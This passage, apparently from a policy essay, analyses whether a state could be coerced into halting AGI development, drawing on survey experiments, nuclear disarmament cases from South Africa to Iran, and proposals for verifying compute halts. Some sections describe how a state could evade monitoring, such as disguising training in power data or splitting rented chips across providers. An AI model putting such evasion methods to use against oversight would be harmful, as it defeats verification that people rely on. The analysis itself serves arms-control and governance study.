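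The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept to a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands or pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then recommended an American reply to the demand, ranging from accepting it to rejecting it at all costs. They also estimated how likely China was to challenge US forces if Washington refused, which measured belief in the threat, and if Washington gave in, which measured belief in the promise.

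The table shows how far each fact moved the average answer, with controls for characteristics such as age, education and party. Respondents answered the two questions about belief on five-point scales and gave their advice on a four-point scale.

| Fact in the story | Belief in the threat | Belief in the promise | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
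| China kept its last agreement | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.35 | −0.25 |

Cebul and colleagues found that respondents were more likely to believe China's threat when China was powerful, but less likely to believe its promise not to punish them if they complied. The effect on the threat was about twice as large, and on balance respondents were more willing to give in to a strong China than to a weak one. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without detectably weakening the threat, and they estimate that it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

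Restraint did not make respondents trust China, though. Before the researchers added controls, average belief in the promise was 1.72 on a scale from 0 to 4 when China had pressed Vietnam for more, and 2.06 when it had kept its word. Even at 2.06, respondents on average thought further pressure about as likely as not.

Cebul and colleagues tested their theory on members of the public, who tend to be less patient than policymakers and worse at anticipating an opponent's next move. They argue that this makes the test harder, because ordinary respondents are more likely to focus on the immediate threat and ignore the promise. They found similar results among respondents who more closely resembled policymakers, but accept that the effects could be larger or smaller among real elites. The stakes in the scenario were also modest, since the dispute was over islands that an ally administers and the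 threat fell well short of nuclear attack.

For AGI, the larger difficulty is establishing a record of restraint. In the survey, China had settled one island dispute before it raised another, but no state has yet kept or broken a bargain to stop AGI. A coercer would therefore have to point to its behaviour in other disputes. A reputation for restraint can also fade, and a halt to AGI might have to outlast several governments. Bismarck's restraint after Germany's victories over Austria and France reassured other powers for a time, but his successors undid that reassurance.

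### Being overtaken after stopping

If the leader stops alone, the state that threatened it can overtake it. Suppose the coercer is one year behind and both have been advancing at the same pace. The coercer will catch up a year after the leader stops, and a year later it will be a year ahead. If the coercer was right that a lead in AGI could be decisive, the former leader will then have as much to fear as the coercer did when it made the threat. The coercer would therefore have to promise something about its own AI work as well as promising not to attack.

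The payoff model can include the danger of being overtaken. In the starting case, compliance was worth −5 and cheating −8. A 10 percent chance of a loss worth 40 would lower compliance to −9. If secret work removed that chance, cheating would stay at −8 and become the better choice. If secret work only halved it, cheating would fall to −10 and compliance would still be slightly better. So a leader would be more tempted to cheat if it thought a small covert project could keep up with an open one.

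Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why others find it hard to trust a state whose power is growing. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, even if its intentions are hostile, because opposition could stop its rise. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how it will act when it is strong. American observers had this problem with China in the early 2000s, when even a hostile China would have gained by cooperating. A rising state's threats are easier to believe, because a state that is willing to fight now will be more willing once it is stronger. By extension, if the leading country halted AGI development, the lagging coercer would become a rising power, and the leader would have more reason to believe the coercer's threats and less reason to believe its assurances.

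The coercer could also halt its own frontier work, provided each side could check the other. But Yoder notes that the most prominent ways of showing good intentions put even sincere states at a disadvantage. For example, a country that limits its own forces becomes more vulnerable to third parties. If other countries were still working on AI, a sincere coercer might refuse to stop its own work for this reason, and the target could not tell that refusal from bad faith.

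A public pledge would require less of the coercer, but it might not bind its government. Yoder argues that hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader for going back on a concession to an adversary. He cites experiments in which the political penalty for breaking an assurance was smaller than the penalty for failing to carry out a threat, or was absent. Levy and others found that leaders do face a penalty for entering conflicts they had promised to avoid. That finding is consistent with a smaller penalty for broken assurances, but not with no penalty. A broken promise about computing research would probably anger voters less than a broken promise to stay out of a war.

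### Whether weakness makes the promise easier to believe

Pauly expects targets to find assurances easier to believe between roughly equal powers, because each side can punish the other for cheating. The Cuban missile crisis offers some support. Pauly cites Russian archives suggesting that Khrushchev was prepared to withdraw his missiles in return for the American pledge not to invade Cuba, even without the secret deal to remove American missiles from Turkey. Most scholars give the Turkish missiles more weight. If power makes promises harder to believe, a state lagging in AI might seem better able to reassure its target than a stronger coercer would be. An AI leader with its own nuclear weapons could also hit back if the coercer broke its word.

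There is little evidence that weakness by itself helps a coercer. Cebul and colleagues leave open whether weakness is enough to make an assurance credible, and in their survey the advantage was about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva examines a dataset in which compellent threats succeed more often when the coercer has no nuclear weapons or is weaker in conventional forces. The post treats this as a reason to look harder at the data, not as proof that weakness helps. One likely explanation is that weak states make threats only when they are fairly sure of succeeding.

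A lagging nuclear power is also weak only in AI, and its missiles may be as destructive as the leader's. Immediately after the leader complied, its ability to retaliate would still restrain the coercer, so the leader could reasonably believe that it was safe from immediate attack. But if the coercer went on to build AGI and used it to disable the leader's arsenal, that restraint would be gone. By stopping its own AGI development, the leader would help the coercer overcome the weakness that had made its promise not to attack believable.

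Pauly distinguishes a target's fear that the coercer will break its word at once from its fear that the coercer will do so later. He thinks the first matters more, since a target that expects relief now may accept a bargain that it doubts will last. That may not hold for AGI. If a coercer broke its word slowly, a state that had closed a nuclear programme might have time to reopen it, but a state that had been leading in AI might not have evidence of bad faith until the coercer was too far ahead to catch.

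## What happened when states were pressed to give up nuclear programmes

No state has forced another to stop developing AGI, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons programmes. Pauly lists 21 attempts to make a state abandon or limit its programme by threatening sanctions or force. Fifteen brought at least a partial concession, a much better record than compellent threats generally have. By his dates, though, five of the fifteen concessions lasted less than ten years. He also counts South Africa's disarmament in 1989 as a concession, although he thinks domestic politics was the main cause.

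South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran account for eight of the 21 attempts. Pauly chose them because each had a serious weapons programme, came under pressure and gave way at some point, and because he could find evidence of what their leaders were thinking. His selection leaves out countries such as Pakistan, which kept going and got the bomb. All four were also much weaker than the United States, their main coercer, and none could have retaliated with nuclear weapons on any significant scale. South Africa built six bombs, but it planned to reveal or test one in a crisis so that the Americans would come to its aid. The United States also already had nuclear weapons, so a target that gave up its programme was not letting its coercer overtake it, whereas a leader in AI that stopped might be.

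### South Africa

From 1975 the United States and others pressed South Africa to sign the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Signing would also have meant opening all its nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Many of the same governments were demanding that South Africa end apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white minority rule. The punishments for apartheid and for refusing to sign overlapped, and included a UN arms embargo, a ban on nuclear fuel and eventually broad economic sanctions.

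The narrow demand that South Africa not test a nuclear weapon did succeed. In July 1977 Soviet satellites photographed drilling equipment in the Kalahari Desert, where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests. The American ambassador showed the foreign minister a set of photographs, and within weeks South Africa had promised not to test. President Carter was willing to let South Africa lie about what the shafts were for. The demand probably worked because a test would have been hard to hide.

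South Africa kept building bombs, which were easier to hide. Its officials expected sanctions over apartheid whatever they did about nuclear weapons. Pauly quotes Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." South Africa finished its first device in 1979. The CIA suspected this but couldn't prove it, and seems never to have learned of the building where South Africa stored its weapons. During the 1980s South Africa also held talks with the IAEA about inspecting a new enrichment plant, but officials had privately agreed to drag the talks out for as long as possible.

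By 1985 South Africa's economy was growing more slowly than its population. A cabinet committee reconsidered the weapons programme that year and decided to carry on with the planned seven bombs. The next year the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto of a sanctions law that also banned nuclear trade with South Africa until it signed the NPT. The law set five conditions for lifting its main sanctions, all of them about apartheid and political freedom, so signing the NPT would have reopened nuclear trade at most and left the main sanctions in place.

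South Africa's government also wanted the bomb because it feared the Soviet Union and because Cuban troops were fighting its forces in Angola. Pauly thinks this explains why it built nuclear weapons but not why it refused to bargain them away once sanctions hurt. The reasons for the two decisions are hard to separate, since a government that badly wants a weapon will be quick to believe that giving it up would gain nothing.

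F. W. de Klerk, who became South Africa's president in September 1989, decided to end both apartheid and the nuclear programme. The Cubans were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and white leaders did not want to hand nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government. Pauly accepts that these changes mattered more than any promise from the states pressing South Africa. The United States lifted its main sanctions in July 1991, once De Klerk had met the conditions on apartheid and brought South Africa into the NPT.

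De Klerk's government destroyed some of the records and took the bombs apart before inspectors arrived. It planned to admit that it had made weapons-grade uranium but not that it had made weapons. It couldn't deny everything because, according to an internal memo from 1989, even a three-year clean-up would leave traces of highly enriched uranium for inspectors to find. Deleting a file of model weights leaves no comparable residue, so a state hiding AI work would be under less pressure to admit even part of it.

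The inspectors began work in October 1991. They compared the uranium that had gone into each plant with what had come out, and did not ask whether South Africa had built a bomb. De Klerk admitted in March 1993 that it had, and the IAEA then checked records of how uranium had moved between the weapons maker and the state nuclear corporation. In August 1994 the IAEA confirmed that South Africa had dismantled its arsenal.

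Confirming that no uranium was missing took much longer. South Africa had only estimated how much uranium it had thrown away in waste drums, so inspectors had to open and measure every drum. They finished in 2010, nearly nineteen years after they started, in a country whose government had long wanted them to succeed. Nobody was threatening to attack South Africa during this time. A state that thought its rival was months from AGI would be unlikely to wait that long.

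### Iraq

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Sanctions would stay in place until inspectors were satisfied, and a breach could restart the war.

The inspectors had good reason to be suspicious of Iraq. Israel had bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein had responded by putting more resources into a bomb and hiding the work better. The IAEA had visited Iraq's declared sites without finding the secret programme, and American and Israeli intelligence had missed much of it too.

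Saddam ordered the banned weapons destroyed in 1991, but he did not want to admit how many there had been. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, a senior figure in the weapons programmes, advised him to declare only what the inspectors already knew about. Iraq therefore destroyed its undeclared weapons in secret, along with records that could have proved this. It also hid papers showing what had happened to its missile propellant, because they would have revealed that Iraq had made some of the ingredients itself. At the Rashdiya centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the buildings, removed the topsoil and built a replica free of uranium traces. To an inspector, these efforts to cover up past work would have looked much like efforts to hide a programme that still existed.

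Pauly uses recordings of Saddam's meetings, which American forces captured after the 2003 invasion, to show how little Saddam thought he had gained by complying. In August 1991 Saddam complained that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread". In 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in the hope of ending the sanctions, but they remained. The following year Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to try to get them lifted, then backed down.

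In August 1995 Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors and American intelligence. Iraqi officials rushed to admit whatever he might reveal. They put boxes of documents in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a real attempt to come clean, but at the time it made Western analysts more suspicious. The documents showed that Iraq had hidden a larger biological weapons programme than anyone had suspected, so the analysts decided that Iraq was good at hiding things and confessed only when caught. That inference was reasonable, but it led them to miss that Iraq had already disarmed.

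Saddam's advisers increasingly believed that sanctions would continue whether or not Iraq cooperated, and American officials gave them reason to. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. Iraqi leaders also suspected that inspections were a cover for regime change. Inspectors wanted to enter military sites and Saddam's palaces, and a list of former weapons plants could also serve as a list of bombing targets. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He ended cooperation in August 1998, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq that December.

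Inspectors returned in November 2002 under threat of invasion. Hans Blix, who led them, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to provide evidence, but Iraq had already destroyed much of it. When the United States invaded in March 2003, inspectors had spent more than seven years in Iraq without being able to establish whether it had disarmed. American interrogators later brought in a former inspector to clear up old discrepancies. This surprised the captured Iraqi scientists, because they had assumed that the questions were only an excuse.

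Some scholars blame weak threats for Iraq's defiance, since Saddam could smuggle around the sanctions and doubted that Washington would risk many casualties. Others think he wanted Iran and Israel to believe that he still had weapons, though Pauly finds no new evidence for this. Pauly accepts that after 1998 the demand for Saddam's removal was itself a large obstacle. He admits that his theory can't explain why Iraq let the inspectors back in 2002, when the threat of war was growing and nobody was offering Saddam a credible way out. The threat of force alone seems to have achieved that, although by then Iraq had no programme left to give up.

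### Libya

Muammar Qaddafi had wanted a nuclear weapon since soon after he took power in Libya in 1969. By the late 1990s his country was under sanctions for its weapons programmes and for the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie. In 1998 the United States and Britain separated the two disputes. UN sanctions would end if Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing for trial, while American sanctions would stay until it gave up its weapons. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999 and the UN suspended its sanctions, so Qaddafi had seen one concession bring the promised relief.

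Threats alone were less successful. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush warned Libya, through Algeria's president, that he would destroy its weapons if it kept them. Around the same time, Libya paid $100 million to $200 million for a complete enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology. The plant was to have 10,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

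Qaddafi's son approached British intelligence in early 2003, and secret talks opened in March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Qaddafi feared that the Americans would use a confession against him, as he thought they had with Saddam. In October a British official told the Libyans about the interception of the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in November the negotiators shared a recording of Khan. They also kept likely opponents of a deal away from the talks, including John Bolton, a senior State Department official who had wanted Bush to name Libya as part of the "axis of evil". British and American experts spent about three weeks in Libya over two visits before it announced on 19 December that it would give up its programmes. Aircraft took the most sensitive equipment to the United States early in 2004, but the IAEA went on checking Libya's account until 2008.

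Bush and Vice President Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Libya to give up its nuclear programme. Cheney often said that Libya gave in five days after American troops captured Saddam. Pauly objects that the talks began before the invasion, and that Saddam's capture made Qaddafi hesitate until he had spoken to Tony Blair by phone. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because an American army was already gathering on Iraq's border when the talks began. His better argument is that Qaddafi conceded only after months of reassurance, even though the threat was about as frightening in March as in December.

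As well as receiving reassurance, Qaddafi learned in those months how much his coercers knew. Pauly thinks the ship and the recording helped because they showed him that a confession would reveal little that his coercers didn't already know. They also showed him that Britain and the United States had penetrated Khan's network and would probably discover his next secret purchase. In the payoff model, the first effect lowers q and the second raises d. Either would favour compliance, and we can't tell from the events of 2003 which mattered more. Both depended on excellent intelligence, which a coercer might not have about a rival's AI projects.

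Libya may also have had less to lose than the other three. It had few trained scientists, and many of its centrifuges were outdated models that Pakistan could not get working. Pauly replies that Qaddafi believed in the programme and kept spending heavily on it. Still, the leading AI state would have to give up something that already worked.

### Iran

Iran's case gives more support to the view that force is what matters. In 2003, with American troops in neighbouring Iraq, Iran scaled back a secret effort to design a nuclear weapon, and Pauly finds that nobody had tried to reassure it. That fits his view that severe threats need less assurance, but the concession was only partial, since Iran kept its nuclear programme and moved to work it could more easily deny.

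A broader agreement took until 2015. Iran promised the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that it would limit its programme and accept closer inspection. It could enrich uranium to 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. The pressure came mainly from sanctions, though Israeli air strikes were also possible. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book, Pauly credits the Obama administration with separating the nuclear demands from its complaints about missiles and foreign policy. Congress had also agreed to limits on its power over sanctions relief, and Israel had decided not to attack for the time being. Other explanations give more weight to the election of a new Iranian president and to the economic benefits offered.

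The IAEA confirmed in January 2016, about six months after the agreement, that Iran had taken its first steps. President Trump withdrew from the agreement two years later. Iran began restricting inspections, according to KIOS's *U.S. holds indirect talks with Iran, with a U.S. military commander present* (2026), and eventually enriched uranium to 60 percent. Inspectors were still visiting Iranian sites almost every day until June 2025.

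The United States and Iran held five rounds of talks in 2025 before Israel attacked that June and the United States bombed three nuclear sites (Ebrahim and Salem, 2026, *Trump confirms more talks with Iran as Tehran stands firm*). On 12 June, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. The bombing started before they could visit, and no inspector has ever seen the plant (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*). This timing is unlikely to encourage other governments to disclose their sites, although it does not show that the disclosure caused the attack.

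Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors into some undamaged sites but kept them out of the bombed ones. By November 2025 the agency had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Inspectors account for nuclear material by keeping an unbroken record of where it is. Once that record has a gap, they have to find and measure the material again.

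When talks resumed in February 2026, Washington wanted Iran to stop all enrichment and cut back its missile programme and support for armed groups. Iran was considering sending half of its most highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest, according to Reuters' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative*. Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, said President Trump was curious why Iran had not "capitulated". On 26 February Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, announced "significant progress" and said technical talks would follow within days. Iranian state television reported that Iran would keep enriching and had refused to send uranium abroad, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

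The heaviest fighting died down in April. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that a memorandum ended the war in June, although Bloomberg still described it as ongoing in November and Iranian officials say it has not ended for good. Vice President Vance announced in June that inspectors would return. According to The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Iran said it would cooperate only as far as its existing obligations and its own laws required. By mid-November, inspectors had made only one visit to Iran that year, to the Bushehr nuclear power station.

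On 13 November the IAEA told its member states that it still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. With further enrichment, that could be enough for up to ten weapons. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, had said in October that he had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants since June 2025. Satellites can show whether anyone is rebuilding a plant. They also show vehicles coming and going at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran is believed to keep the uranium, but they can't show what is inside. A state watching for secret AGI work would have a similar problem, since it might see large buildings but not copied files.

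Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening to attack it (JNS, *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*). Its deputy foreign minister suggested on 15 November that the agency probably wanted to see how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). Iran also said that a $20 million US reward for information about its nuclear programme could tempt inspectors to spy. Trump said on 12 November that he did not need a deal. The IAEA cannot vouch for Iran without access, which Iran will not grant until the threat is lifted.

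### What a later target might learn

A government under pressure over AGI would know what happened to Qaddafi. In 2003 Britain and the United States worked hard to convince him that he would not be the next Saddam, and in 2011 their air power helped rebels overthrow him. By then both countries had new leaders, and they were intervening in a civil war, not enforcing a demand about weapons. His fall is therefore weak evidence of whether Bush and Blair were sincere, but it shows that a promise can fail after the leaders who made it leave office. Keeping his nuclear programme might not have saved Qaddafi, since Libya might never have managed to build a bomb.

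Iran signed its nuclear agreement less than four years after Qaddafi's death. Pauly argues in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* that this shows a coercer can overcome a reputation for breaking promises. But the United States left the agreement after three years, and Iran's leaders may now think they should have paid more attention to Libya. Pauly expects broken assurances to be rare in the historical record, because a coercer that nobody trusts will seldom win a concession. Even so, he counts Libya, Iran and Ukraine among the victims of broken assurances.

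The attacks on Iran are harder to interpret. Iran was no longer keeping to the 2015 limits and refused to stop enriching, so a coercer could say that it was punishing defiance. But a target might notice that Iran was bombed twice during negotiations, and that it had enough enriched uranium to frighten its enemies but no nuclear weapon to deter them. That suggests it is dangerous to be close to a powerful technology without having it. Trump said in November 2026 that he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer", the Arms Control Association reported. An AI leader with its own nuclear arsenal would be much safer than Iran was. But if it came to believe that AGI would protect it, it might respond to an ultimatum by trying to build it sooner.

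## Showing that known data centres and rented computing have stopped frontier work

Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that AI has no equivalent test, because computations leave no physical traces. A chip that helped train a frontier model last week looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. A leader that gave in to a threat would need some other way to show what its chips had been doing, even in data centres its rival already knew about. How hard that would be depends on what it had agreed to stop.

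### Four things "stop" could mean

A halt is easiest to prove if the leader switches off its AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort for states that don't trust subtler monitoring. They would cut the power or disconnect the hardware, and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. The inspectors would need no access to code and would be unlikely to make a mistake. But the leader would lose every service that runs on those chips, which makes this one of the hardest halts to accept.

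A ban on training above a compute limit is harder to check. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, the leader can keep running its existing models and training small ones, so inspectors have to establish that no single job exceeded the limit. They need an upper bound on the computation used to train each model, but they don't need to understand the models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a limit of this kind as an example because the size of a model's initial training is sometimes a rough guide to its risk. They add that states may eventually have to cover later stages of training and inference. Otherwise a leader could keep every initial training run under the limit and still improve its models.

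A ban on new frontier models would close that gap, but inspectors would then have to judge the results of the work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that inspectors could detect forbidden development because it would produce a better-performing model with a suspect training history. To spot such a model, inspectors would need to know about every large model in the country and have good tests of what each can do. Scher and Thiergart think the science of such tests is still in its early stages. Companies also keep updating models already in use, so someone would have to decide when an update counts as a new model.

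Capability research, the search for methods that make models better, is the hardest to rule out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a state that develops new methods in small secret data centres and then uses them for large training runs at monitored ones. Inspectors could use software to review the training code at monitored sites and check that every algorithm was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. This might stop a state from using new methods on its largest clusters, but it wouldn't prevent the research that produces them.

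Even a rule that inspectors can check well may not address what the coercer fears. Baker and colleagues warn that proving a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations does not show that the limit makes anyone safer. If the coercer set the limit too high, it could receive perfect evidence of compliance and still feel threatened.

### Checking a declared data centre

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state did the work it reported and that this work follows the rules. They must also confirm that nobody is using the known data centres for anything else, and that the state has no large undeclared data centres. The system is only about as good as the task inspectors do worst, because a state that wants to cheat will exploit that one.

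The paper proposes six layers of checks. One relies on security features inside AI chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one with network taps and the other with sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle cover all four tasks, so several would back each other up. The proposals draw on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. They apply to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. The paper came out before any formal peer review.

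The leader might say that it uses a site with 100,000 chips only to answer customers' requests. Inspectors would begin by counting the chips. They could compare the total with records of where chips have gone, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes, and install cameras to check that none leave. They could also check the building against its plans for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips that report their location by replying to servers around the world. The delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies. Inspectors could count and locate every chip without learning what the chips are computing.

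Measuring a data centre's power use can help show whether it is training a large model. Training usually uses thousands of chips working in step. They all compute, exchange results and compute again, and the site's power use rises and falls with that rhythm. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) have since supplied some in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They wrote software that follows the rhythm as it drifts, and tested it on simulated power data from a site that claimed to be doing only inference. The software caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

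Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each round so much that the software could no longer detect the rhythm. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good result. In the payoff model, a meter like this would raise d, the chance that a cheat is punished, and lower a, the share of the programme's value that a cheat can keep.

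At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a coercer that ran the day-long test on a hundred honest sites every day would get about three dozen false alarms a year, so it would want some other kind of evidence before it treated an alarm as cheating. The rates also come from simulations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Classifiers that also use measures such as network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in records from an MIT computing cluster, but the people who ran those jobs presumably weren't trying to disguise them.

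Inspectors could also use sensors to estimate the chips' total work and compare it with what the leader declared. Baker and colleagues expect these estimates to have sizeable margins of error. At the imagined 100,000-chip site, a 5 percent error would leave the equivalent of 5,000 chips unaccounted for, or 1.8 million chip-days over a year. A frontier training run could fit within that error, since 10,000 chips running for a hundred days, enough for nearly 10^26 FLOP, use only 1 million chip-days.

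Network traffic is more informative than power use, but it has to be monitored from inside the building. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the traffic that identifies a training run stays on the site's internal network, which a state can cut off from the internet. Inspectors would need taps that record a random sample of the traffic between chips. Taps with access to all of that traffic would require changes to hardware that is proprietary or comes in the same package as the chips. The leader would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or hand over the keys.

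Inspectors would then need to know that nobody had rewritten the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that sits where data enter and leave the site. It calculates a timestamped hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. If inspectors later ask about a particular hour, the leader has to produce data that match the hash, so it can't invent a more innocent version of its work after learning what they suspect. The design is only schematic, and it doesn't determine whether the recorded work was allowed.

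The leader might still declare work it never did in order to hide other work. Inspectors could catch this by re-running random pieces of the declared work and checking whether the results roughly match. If the leader had falsified 1 percent of its records, re-running 300 pieces would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false piece. They might not recognise it, because a determined cheat can prepare code and data designed to pass. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes among the unsolved problems. Both sides would also have to trust the computers that do the re-running. The inspectors could supply and guard the machines while the leader controls what information leaves the building, but Scher and Thiergart call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order".

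States could instead limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Answering a customer sends little data over the slow links, but groups that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. A one-gigabit-per-second link would take about four and a half hours to send a full set of updates for a trillion-weight model, but it could carry some 20 million words of text every second. The site could keep serving customers but would be nearly useless for training a large model in the usual way. Inspectors would have to monitor the cabling but would not need to read any code. The limit would be less effective against training methods that exchange less data. It would also be less effective against reinforcement learning, which rewards a model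 for completing tasks, because much of that work consists of running the model.

The chips themselves would provide the clearest evidence if they signed certificates stating what code and data they had used. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips could stop a determined state from forging these certificates. They mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor that would monitor the data entering and leaving an AI chip and could block a training run that broke the rules.

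Inspectors could also talk to the staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. A state that wanted to cheat on that scale would need many people to keep quiet. But it could use a smaller, loyal team and watch them closely, and the more AI research it automated, the fewer people would know.

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them. The table shows how ready each method is, and also draws on Baker and colleagues and on Kimpson and colleagues.

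| Method | Usable now? | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, installing cameras | Yes, if the state grants access | A way to trace chips sold earlier |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowing | Yes | Protection for people who talk |
| Power metering | Tested in simulation | Suitable sensors and trials at real sites |
| Limits on connections | Nearly | Minor changes to existing equipment |
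| Network taps | Only partial versions | Redesigned hardware and better analysis |
| Re-running samples | No | Trusted computers and tests for fakes |
| FlexHEG | No | Under two years to design and test one version (2024 estimate), then installation |
| Certificates from the chips | Not reliably | More secure chips, perhaps millions of them |

A coercer that issued an ultimatum with a deadline of a few months would have to rely on the methods near the top of the table. With these it could learn where the chips were and what the staff said, but not much about what the chips were computing. It could partly make up for this lack of information by demanding more access, which would expose the leader's secrets, or by demanding that the chips be switched off.

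### Rented computing

Developers can rent chips from cloud providers in other countries, so one of the leader's companies could train a model abroad even if inspectors visited every site in the leader's territory. Baker and colleagues conclude that an agreement would need commitments from every state that hosts large amounts of AI compute. Those states would have to admit inspectors because of a dispute between two others. If one refused, the leader could not prove that its companies weren't renting chips there, even if it had stopped in good faith.

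A developer could also split its work among several providers. If it needed 10,000 chips, it could rent 2,000 from each of five providers, and none would see an unusually large job. Baker and colleagues would count all the chips under one organisation's control as a single cluster, wherever they are. That would require someone to compare the providers' customer lists and identify front companies.

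Chips at separate sites are harder to use together for training, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to get easier. They think sites with around 5,000 chips each might do a large training run together, so inspectors might have to watch quite small data centres. An H100, a widely used AI chip, draws 700 watts, so 5,000 of them draw 3.5 megawatts before cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would miss a 5,000-chip site if they checked only data centres above 10 megawatts, and few inspectorates could cover all those above 0.1 megawatts.

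Cloud providers already log which chips each customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and bandwidth they use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A customer that rented thousands of closely connected chips for months would stand out. Investigators could also check whether its explanation was plausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of a large AI company implausibly claiming to have spent a billion dollars of compute on weather simulations. But the logs don't contain the work itself, and a provider could falsify them if its government told it to.

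A customer may use the same chips to serve the public one day and train a model the next, with little change in the bill. An inspector who visited every few months would probably miss the switch. The IAEA can time its visits according to how long a state would need to make enough uranium for a weapon, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody can yet forecast AI progress well enough to do the same. Permanent power meters would be better than visits, but at a cloud site they would also detect plenty of legitimate training by small customers. Inspectors would have to match the readings to customer records and add up each customer's use.

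Anyone who found a violation would still have to work out who was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations. Suspicion would then fall on a customer whose provider reported it, or on a provider that failed to report. That might be enough to decide whom to fine, but a coercer that has threatened a nuclear attack would need to know whether the leader's government was behind the violation. Otherwise, a company that secretly rented chips in a third country could get its government punished for something that government had tried to prevent.

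### Telling a superintelligence project from ordinary AI

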